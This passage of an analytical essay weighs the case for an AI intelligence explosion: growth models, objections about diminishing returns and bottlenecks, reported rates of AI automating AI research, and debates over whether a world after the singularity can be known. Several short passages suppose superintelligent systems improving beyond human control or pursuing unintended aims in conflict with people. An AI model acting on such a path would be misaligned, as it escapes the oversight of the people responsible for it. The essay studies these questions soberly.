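It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is far looser than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to prevent the next step. If the explosion doesn't happen, Chalmers thinks the most likely reason is a lack of will or active prevention.

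Chalmers supports premise 1 with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that even a perfect imitation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by judging intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

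Premise 2 depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to create greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

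This premise has held up well. Developers now build their strongest systems with machine learning, and have made them more capable year after year by using more computing power, more data and better training. An opponent could still suspect that systems that learn from human writing will stall near the human level. Ord lists training data among the possible limits, because people have left much of what they know unwritten. Chess and Go programs got past that limit by playing against themselves, but few other fields have such a clear measure of success.

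### Whether each generation can outdo the last

Premise 3 is the intelligence explosion proper. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, 50 generations multiply intelligence by about 117. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point, no matter how many generations follow.

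Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is that Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person, helped to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this evidence is far too weak, and both of his reasons seem right. First, the example comes from the early years of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that proportionality would hold through a hundred rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

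Thorstad argues more generally that ideas become harder to find, and he has good data. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new medicines approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put vastly more people and money into semiconductor research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad sees no reason why AI systems that do AI research should escape this, since the difficulty comes from the problems, whoever works on them.

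He uses the same figures against Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the speed of an intelligence explosion as the design effort going into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He supposed that systems had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that they get easier to improve as they get better. On that assumption, growth becomes hyperbolic once the system supplies the effort itself. But the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising.

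Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, however, because the amount of research effort would be growing as well. Ord shows this with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find. If the labour comes from a fixed number of people, A grows more slowly than an exponential. But if AI does the research, more efficient software means more researchers. L becomes C × A, where C is the available computing power, and the equation turns into:

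dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, growth is now hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, for example, the exponent on A is 1.2 and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. If β is 0.9, the exponent is 0.8 and A eventually grows like the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether they get harder faster than the workforce grows.

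Nobody knows the answer for AI as a whole. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, uses estimates of this balance for particular kinds of software, where a value above 1 means runaway growth. A reader who checked the figure for linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, found a 90 per cent interval from 0.82 to 2.42, which Kirk-Giannini and Davidson accepted as a correction. Because the interval includes values both above and below 1, it is compatible with either runaway growth or growth that fizzles out.

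In the same discussion, Kirk-Giannini imagined a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that could duplicate her. A company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates, but each new Ava would be as good as the first. A critic replied that a company staffed by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory" in which all her blind spots became permanent, and that science advances through disagreement among people who think differently. In terms of the equation, the critic expects λ to be low. Both accept that the first few copies would be worth about as much as new colleagues, but they disagree about how much the thousandth copy would add.

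In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse base their case on the quantity of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide, and they estimate that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster. This hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, the total will begin to grow at roughly the AI rate. Their argument doesn't require machines cleverer than the best scientists, and it is consistent with Thorstad's data. Chip makers kept Moore's law going through an eighteenfold fall in productivity by adding researchers, and they might do so again with AI researchers. The argument is weakest in how it counts research effort, because a million AI systems that can't tell a promising idea from a dull one don't add up to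 a research community.

Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast but the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Many parts of AI research might be hard to speed up, such as building chip factories, generating electricity and waiting for large experiments to finish. This is a strong objection to growth without limit, but a much weaker one to a large one-off acceleration. Ord observes that if AI made its own development ten times faster and changed nothing else, people would face a decade's worth of progress every year, along with most of the dangers they fear from an explosion.

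Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power led to only linear growth in Elo ratings, the scores that rank players. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, and each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Ord therefore reckons that the same programs improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither scale is the true one, so it is hard to say whether returns to computing are really diminishing.

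Defenders of the idea can respond to these objections with a strong claim or a weaker one. The strong claim is that AI will rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than anyone has offered, though he doesn't say it is impossible. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson consider the weaker claim much easier to defend and nearly as worrying.

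### When the feedback runs away

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of how the feedback could run away. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the research that makes this happen. When their hardware becomes twice as fast, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The steps add up to a finite total:

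2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | 1 million |
| 30th | 0.1 seconds | 4 years less 0.1 seconds | 1 billion |

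Infinitely many doublings fit into the four years, so the model has a finite-time singularity, as a hyperbolic curve does. Reality has to depart from the model before the doublings come two minutes apart, because no factory can develop, build and install a new generation of chips that quickly.

Suppose, then, that no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings happen as before. After that the speed doubles every three months for as long as the process lasts, and by the end of year 10 it is about 540 million times its starting value. That is extremely fast progress, but from the fourth doubling onwards it is ordinary exponential growth, which has no singularity.

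Ord turns this observation into a general rule. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the successive generation times, and G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on are the gains in capability that each generation brings, growth has a singularity exactly when:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit.

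If the times between generations don't add up to a finite total, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date, so the total gain in capability by then is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability stays below a fixed limit even after infinitely many generations. If the times have a finite total and the gains don't, capability passes every level before that total time has elapsed.

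Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and increases once a year by the square of its current value. It goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and after six years it exceeds 10 trillion. Yet it is finite in every year, because each generation takes a year. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the step-by-step system has only reached 2. Models that treat improvement as continuous can therefore produce a singularity purely because they leave out the time each generation takes.

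In the opposite case, the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, but so slowly that a million generations add up to only about 14. The system still reaches infinity in a finite time if the generation times shrink slightly faster than the gains, as 1/n^1.01, but not if they shrink as 1/n, however large the gains are.

The fixed delay that Li and colleagues studied has the same effect as a fixed generation time. Ord shows that a delay which shrinks towards zero fast enough would restore the singularity, but he doesn't expect this to happen. Some loops are very short, since an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those improvements soon run out unless the underlying model changes too. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

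He thinks a more plausible explosion would go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive ordinary exponential progress. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much steeper exponential, then levels off as the systems approach some ceiling. That ceiling could be far above human ability or not very far above it. It needn't be the limit of intelligence itself, since the best possible neural network on the best possible silicon chip may still fall well short of that.

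It would be hard to tell which kind of growth was under way while it was happening. A growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month never produces a singularity, but many people would expect one if they saw a measure of AI capability grow by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the process, so no measurement over a few months can confirm them or rule them out. He suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, which would at least show how much further those times could fall.

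The choice of measure can mislead too. Switching to a logarithmic scale, such as Elo, can make exponential progress look linear, but it can't create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But a measure of how long a system works before it makes a mistake becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, which might mean only that it has mastered one kind of task. Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves a little like this, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, not unlimited intelligence.

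### AI systems that already work on AI

AI already does a good deal of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code is only part of research, and in September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index that tries to cover all of it. The index found that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders have reason to want them checked. Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

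Thorstad's point about bottlenecks helps to explain how so much automation can have so little effect on the overall pace. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, the tasks are done one after another, and Claude does its part instantly, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, and research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to take over at least half the work, even if it worked instantly. On the same assumptions, the effect rises steeply as the automated share approaches 100 per cent. Research would go 10 times as fast with 90 per cent of the work automated, and 100 times as fast with 99 per cent. A small effect so far is therefore to be expected whether runaway improvement is about to begin or will never happen.

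The remaining work may also be the hardest to automate. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to step in. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) independently tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the unpublished work rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they fit the worry that AI is improving fastest at work that is easy to check.

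The pattern is similar across the industry. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose with no obvious change of pace while Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. Perhaps the benefits haven't yet reached released models. Or perhaps AI assistance has been making up for ideas getting harder to find, in which case progress would have slowed without it.

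Some researchers expect the larger effects soon. In September, the magazine *Exame* reported on a paper in which more than twenty of them wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would be automating research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. This would remove much of the human work that now limits the pace of research, if longer projects turn out to need the same skills as shorter ones.

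AI researchers have long been divided about the explosion argument. In large surveys in 2016 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers about a version of it in which, once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both surveys, about three in ten respondents thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, and about half thought it unlikely. Thorstad describes the supporters of the singularity hypothesis among AI researchers as a "nontrivial minority", which seems fair, although a tenfold acceleration is a much weaker claim than the one he attacks. The respondents were also judging a hypothetical, since in 2023 no AI company could have reported that its own model wrote most of its code.

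## Whether a future shaped by greater intelligence can be known

According to the event horizon thesis, if AI research produces machines far more intelligent than people, with or without runaway growth, nobody alive today could know what those machines would do with the world. When people call such a future "hard to imagine", they may mean that it is unpredictable, incomprehensible, hard to picture or hard to believe, and each of these can be true without the other three.

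Being unpredictable, incomprehensible, hard to picture and hard to believe are different things. Tonight's lottery numbers are unpredictable, but anyone can understand the draw, picture the numbered balls and believe the result. A dog that has watched its owner go to work hundreds of times waits at the door at the right hour, but nobody could explain to it what a salary is. Descartes's example of a polygon with a thousand sides is hard to picture, because most people's mental image of it would fit a 900-sided polygon equally well. Yet a schoolchild can understand the definition and work out that the angles add up to 179,640 degrees. The hero of Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* knows that all men are mortal, understands what dying is and can see it happening to him, but he can't accept that he is mortal too.

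The event horizon thesis is about both prediction and comprehension. Writers often conflate the two, but a dog can predict what its owner will do without understanding him.

### The opaque wall

Vinge ran into the problem as a writer. In the 1960s he published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and he later recalled proposing a sequel about the first human to get the same treatment. The magazine editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

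By 1993 Vinge thought that science fiction writers in general faced this problem. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that those who tried to work out what technology would do had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future. Even a civilisation spread over a few planets seemed to belong to beings that no human author could portray.

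Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than any human being.
2. Those minds will then make the decisions that shape the world.
3. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being at least as intelligent as that mind.
4. People therefore can't predict what the world will be like from then on.

Vinge relied mostly on analogies with animals. Yudkowsky stated the third step explicitly in his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as part of the strong event horizon claim.

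The second step could fail even if superintelligent machines exist. In a 1998 debate about Vinge's idea, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that people don't dominate bacteria in most of the ways that would matter to bacteria. Machines might likewise take over some niche that people hardly use, and leave much of human life about as predictable as before. Vinge found this plausible, and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He added that "second and third rate superhumans" might be unable to leave Earth.

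The trouble novelists had is evidence only about novels. A novelist has to describe particular people doing particular things on a particular day, while a forecaster can be useful with far less detail. People might therefore still know a good deal about a future that nobody can write a convincing story about.

### What a weak player can know about a strong one

Chess is a good test of the third step, because it offers a measure of how much better one player is than another. If a player's Elo rating is D points above the opponent's, the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

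E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. With a 400-point advantage, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With 800 points it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The best chess programs are now rated roughly 800 points above the best human players, although the two rating lists aren't strictly comparable.

A person can be nearly certain of the result without being able to predict how the game will go. Suppose the weaker player can guess the stronger one's next move half the time, which is generous. The chance of guessing all the moves in a 40-move game is then about one in a trillion. Even a player who guessed right nine times out of ten would predict a whole game correctly less than 2 per cent of the time.

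As the gap in skill between two players widens, the stronger player's moves become harder to guess, but the result becomes easier to predict. The winner is hardest to predict when the two sides are about equal, as they were in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½. If the same holds outside chess, the outcome of a contest between people and machines would be most uncertain while they are closely matched, before the machines pull far ahead.

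Yudkowsky later emphasized this point. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagined Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would have guessed the same next move for either. His belief that Kasparov was the better player still let him predict that Kasparov would win. In a companion post, he imagined a program that picks moves at random, with the same probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. He would be equally unsure what either would do next, but he would expect Kasparov to win. On Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped build in the 2010s, he called this condition "Vingean uncertainty". As a system gets smarter, an observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where they will lead.

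Even predicting an exact move doesn't always require equal skill. The engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't have beaten it, but they could have found out its move in a given position by running a copy of the program. A beginner can predict a stronger player's move when that player is in check and has only one legal reply. Taken literally, the third step is false. At most, people usually can't work out a smarter mind's actions by thinking the problem through themselves.

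Superintelligence is less predictable than a chess result. The Elo forecast works because everyone knows that both players want to win, the rules are fixed, and each player has a record of past games. With a superintelligence, the most serious gap is knowledge of its aim. A forecaster can say that it will probably achieve its aim, but this reveals almost nothing about the future unless the forecaster knows what the aim is. Yudkowsky's prediction that humanity would lose a conflict with such a machine is reasonable, but it takes a separate argument to show that there would be a conflict.

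Bostrom thought in 1998 that people might well know what a superintelligent machine would aim for, because they would build it and could influence its values. He allowed that a serious mistake might give it values nobody intended. That exception now looks large, since developers have to test their systems after training to find out how they behave.

Nielsen argued that known physics and computer science limit what any mind could do, however intelligent. For example, faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible, and so is copying an unknown quantum state, which two groups of physicists proved in 1982 from principles familiar since the 1920s. Vinge agreed that some clearly stated goals are impossible for anyone to achieve. These limits exclude many futures but leave an enormous number open, and we can infer little from them about whether governments or jobs will still exist.

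### The 1998 debate

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised that debate, writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity rarely stuck to one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and then anyone could join two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians' mailing list.

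Many of the commentators disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge had illustrated the claim the year before in an interview that the philosopher Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge said that if someone brought Mark Twain forward to 1997, they could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge's point was that people could understand the results of earlier technical progress, as Twain could, but would understand the world after the Singularity no better than the goldfish understands ours.

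Hanson replied that the goldfish is clueless because it can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can and already have sciences of the mind. He argued that a creature with a human level of thought should be able to understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. This answers the analogy well, since the step from fish to human includes the gain of abstract thought, which may happen only once, but it doesn't prove that there are no further steps of the same kind.

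In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) sent to the list, the programmer Hal Finney questioned the popular argument that people would understand nothing about their successors, just as insects understand nothing about people. He wrote that insects probably don't understand anything at all, so the comparison needs a notion of understanding that fits them. An insect does have a model of the world built into its behaviour, which gets it to flowers and away from predators. The fair question is whether that model works on people at the level of detail the insect needs.

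Simple predictions about humans often work for animals that understand little about people. A butterfly flees from large animals, including some humans who are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived near people without knowing anything about human society. Finney concluded that people might similarly predict some simple things about superhuman minds but be unable to understand most of those minds' mental life.

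His argument refutes the claim that nothing could be predicted, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Natural selection fitted insects to their surroundings over a vast number of generations by eliminating individuals whose behaviour didn't work. People may not get so many attempts. Insects also fail badly when humans do something new, such as spraying a field, even though pesticides matter as much to their survival as predators do. The species that still thrive in kitchens are the ones that happened to survive.

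Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He now argued only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still had an intuition in favour of the stronger claim, but he had come to take seriously the idea of a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's and got its answers from vastly better unconscious processes. To people, it would seem like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge thought this was fairly easy to imagine, because people already rely on mental processes that they can't observe.

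After the restatement, Hanson accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and thought the real disagreement was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that the world might be very hard to envisage after another billion years of progress, whereas Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machine. When Vinge posted his two points again and called everything beyond them speculation, Hanson gave up and wrote that "Singularity" seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Yudkowsky sided with Vinge, but in a post that Hanson (1998) quoted, he said that the idea needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge.

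Hanson's complaint seems fair, because a claim that progress will be less understandable, without specifying how much less or to whom, is very hard to get wrong. Vinge also did not settle on this milder version. In *Vernor Vinge*, the writer Stewart Brand summarises a later talk in which Vinge again said that what comes after the transformation would be unknowable.

Still, the mild claim has some content, which mathematics can illustrate. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) distinguishes between proving that something is true and understanding why. In the nineteenth century, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained the reason through the symmetries of the solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten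 Abel's proof. A machine that succeeds by checking a vast number of cases might produce results like Abel's without any insight like Galois's. Klainerman expects people to keep supplying the new concepts. If he is wrong, mathematicians could have a growing stock of theorems that they can rely on but can't explain, which would fit Vinge's phrase quite well.

### Explanations that no human could follow

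Some philosophers think humans can never understand some parts of reality. Colin McGinn argued for this in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so he saw no reason to expect the human mind, also a product of evolution, to be able to grasp everything.

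McGinn's own example is the link between the brain and consciousness. People can't find neurons by introspecting on their consciousness, or experiences by examining a brain with their senses. McGinn argued that neither method could lead to the concept that would connect the two. He thought the connection was perfectly natural, and that another kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view. He argued that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can. His argument starts from the theory of computation, which shows that even a simple computer can be universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that a more powerful one can. If thinking is a physical process, and computers can simulate physical processes, then a universal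 computer can do any kind of thinking that a mind can. Deutsch believes that human minds are universal in this sense. If he is right, a superintelligence could differ from people only in speed and memory, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity rather than the strong kind, and people could close the gap with better tools.

The universality of computers is solid mathematics, but being able to compute something may not mean being able to understand it. A patient clerk could carry out every step of a program by hand and produce a correct proof without following the argument. Deutsch could answer that understanding the proof is also a computation, which the clerk's brain could perform given enough time and memory. But real brains have limited amounts of both. If an explanation were ten billion words long and every part depended on the others, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day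 would need about 228 years to finish it, and would have forgotten the beginning by then.

Deutsch's argument allows that people might live longer and add memory. Vinge doubted that someone changed in this way would still be the same person. He wrote that an embryo grows into a child who includes everything the embryo was, yet it is hard to describe this as the embryo "just moving along to better things". On this point the two positions are closer than they look, because Deutsch says people can become able to understand anything, while Vinge's warning applies to those who stay as they are.

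Readers can also share the work of understanding an explanation. Damien Sullivan observed in the 1998 discussion that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, although companies keep building them. Sharing helps when separate people can master different parts of the explanation, but not much when the point depends on how the parts fit together and no one person can keep enough of them in mind to see it.

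The difficulty for McGinn is that people can't tell a question the human mind can never answer from one that nobody has solved yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, and within twenty-five years Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to determine it from their light. Comte thought people would lack the evidence, whereas McGinn thinks they lack the concepts. Even so, Comte's mistake is a good reason to distrust any claim that a particular question is permanently out of reach, though the general claim that some such questions exist is harder to dismiss.

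If McGinn is right, a superintelligence might act on truths that nobody could ever explain to a human. People could still predict some of its behaviour, just as anaesthetists know what dose will make a patient unconscious even though they can't explain how a brain produces consciousness.

Deutsch's view leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, since anyone who could describe a discovery in full would already have made it. The future depends on what people discover, so much of it is unpredictable even if humans remain the most intelligent beings. Nobody could predict what superhuman minds would learn, though it could be explained afterwards. If Popper and Deutsch are right, the opaque wall Vinge describes has always been there, and faster minds would only bring it closer.

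### Two meanings of "event horizon"

Vinge and those who follow him use "event horizon" to mean a limit on foresight. Technology executives now usually use it to mean a point of no return, as Bostrom does.

The horizon is an imperfect image of a limit on foresight, because an outside observer can't see beyond it but can calculate a good deal about what happens there. For example, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is about four million times as heavy as the Sun, and according to general relativity, a traveller would reach its centre at most about a minute after crossing its horizon. The theory breaks down only near the centre, at the singularity, which is where Vinge placed the mystery in his original 1983 comparison. He explained in 1998 that he had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". On that reading, the world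 after the Singularity could be known, but nobody yet has the right model.

A limit on foresight also depends on who is making the prediction. Bostrom (1997) objected on a mailing list that if the Singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it won't happen for anyone who can make a meaningful prediction, even if machines transform the world around them. In the 1998 discussion, Michael Lorrey went further, arguing that people's foresight would grow with their intelligence, so the Singularity would always remain in the future. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see a horizon, but he disliked the word "horizon" because it suggested the kind of change people had always adapted to.

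Hanson (1998) distinguished the Singularity from the ordinary difficulty of prediction, which grows the further ahead anyone looks, whatever the starting date. The Singularity also requires a particular date beyond which foresight fails. Without one, the limit of foresight moves forward as time passes, and there is no distinct event to call the Singularity.

Musk declared in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman went further that June: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman, who quotes both, interprets the horizon as a point of no return that people would cross by building a system that can improve itself without their help. He doubts that anyone has built one. According to The Week, the technology executive Robert Szczerba also sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control and doesn't think "we've passed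 a point of no return".

Passing a point of no return doesn't necessarily make the future harder to predict. Someone who jumps off a diving board can't go back but knows where they will land. Equally, a walker who can't see ahead in thick fog can still turn round. Altman can therefore say that the horizon is behind us and make confident predictions without contradicting himself. But he needs separate evidence for each claim, because evidence for one would do little to support the other.

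Bostrom remarked that people might cross the horizon without noticing. This is true of large black holes, where gravity at the horizon is too even to pull a traveller apart. His remark also implies that an ordinary day is no evidence of whether people have crossed the horizon, because daily life would look the same either way.

Whether a place lies inside an event horizon depends on whether light from there will ever escape, which can depend on what falls into the black hole later. Because of this complication, which Bostrom didn't mention, people on board could not use any instrument to tell at the time whether they were inside the horizon. A point of no return with AI would be similar, since it depends on what people will later be able and willing to undo. Marcus insists that people can still switch the systems off, and says they don't "mainly because of greed." If he is right about the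 greed, and it lasts, people might already have passed the point of no return even though they can still switch the systems off.

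## Why people underestimate compounding growth

People underestimate compounding growth even when they could predict it with simple arithmetic. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon. It reaches 8 after one year, having doubled three times, and 512 after three years, having doubled nine times. Someone who sees it gain 7 in the first year and expects the same gain every year will predict 22 after three years, and will expect it to take 73 years to reach 512.

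Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias, the tendency to judge compounding growth as if it were closer to a straight line. Few people assume a perfectly straight line, which would give 22. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes two main models of how people estimate instead. In one, people shrink the exponent. If the true value after t years is N₀(1 + r)^t, they expect N₀(1 + r)^(βt), where β is between 0 and 1. In the other, they estimate a mixture of the true curve and the straight line.

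In the example, a person with a β of one half expects about 23 after three years, and a person who mixes the curve and the line equally expects 267. After six years the true value is 262,144, but the first person expects 512 and the second about 131,000. The second person's estimate is always at least half the true value, while the first person's shrunken exponent makes their estimate a smaller and smaller fraction of it over time.

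### From pollution to the pandemic

Later researchers usually start from an experiment in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) by the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria. They showed participants a pollution index for 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) and asked them to estimate its value in 1979. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would take the index to roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half of that.

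Across such tasks β was typically below 0.2, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a follow-up that Wagenaar published with Timmers in 1978. With a β of 0.2, people would continue a series that multiplies by 2.7 each year as if it multiplied by 1.2. Seeing a longer series didn't help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, also by Timmers and Wagenaar, found a much smaller error when the numbers went down. Kurzweil's numbers would have gone down if he had plotted the price of a calculation instead of the number of calculations that $1,000 could buy.

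The answer of 22,000 to the pollution question is right only if pollution keeps compounding, and the five figures given can't guarantee that. A sensible person might expect a government to step in, or the factories to run short of fuel, before the index rose another 150-fold. Some people who gave low answers may have been forecasting an S-curve, in which growth slows and levels off.

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, researchers could compare people's guesses about growth with real case counts. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated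 the growth over the period, by 45.7 per cent on average.

In the second study, half the participants were told that many people make this mistake and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more. But the warning also included the doubling time, a useful fact that the other half didn't get.

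The third study is better controlled because all participants got the same information, the doubling time and the current number of cases, before estimating the number 15 days ahead. Half of them had to work towards it in three-day steps, which made them do the doublings one at a time. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of the participants who jumped straight to the end, and they were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown.

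People underestimate exponential growth even when they are paid for accuracy. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) offered participants in 43 countries a bonus for good predictions. Participants saw three weeks of case numbers from an unnamed country and predicted the next two weeks. For the early phase of an outbreak, the median prediction for the fifth week was 1,081 cases, against an actual average of 9,189. For a later phase, it was 18,000, against 55,934. The predictions were closer to a straight line than to the real curve, but Banerjee and colleagues found no evidence that people were simply extending a line. Living through exponential growth doesn't seem to teach people to predict it, since participants in countries with more advanced outbreaks did worse than those in countries with few cases.

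### Growth rates, doubling times and graphs

The wording of a question greatly affects how well people estimate compounding growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities and none in science or engineering, about an imaginary disease. A country has 974 cases, growing by 26 per cent a day, or doubling every three days. Precautions would slow this to 9 per cent a day, or doubling every eight days. One group saw growth rates and estimated the number of cases, a second saw doubling times and did the same, and two more groups estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. Participants were not supposed to use calculators.

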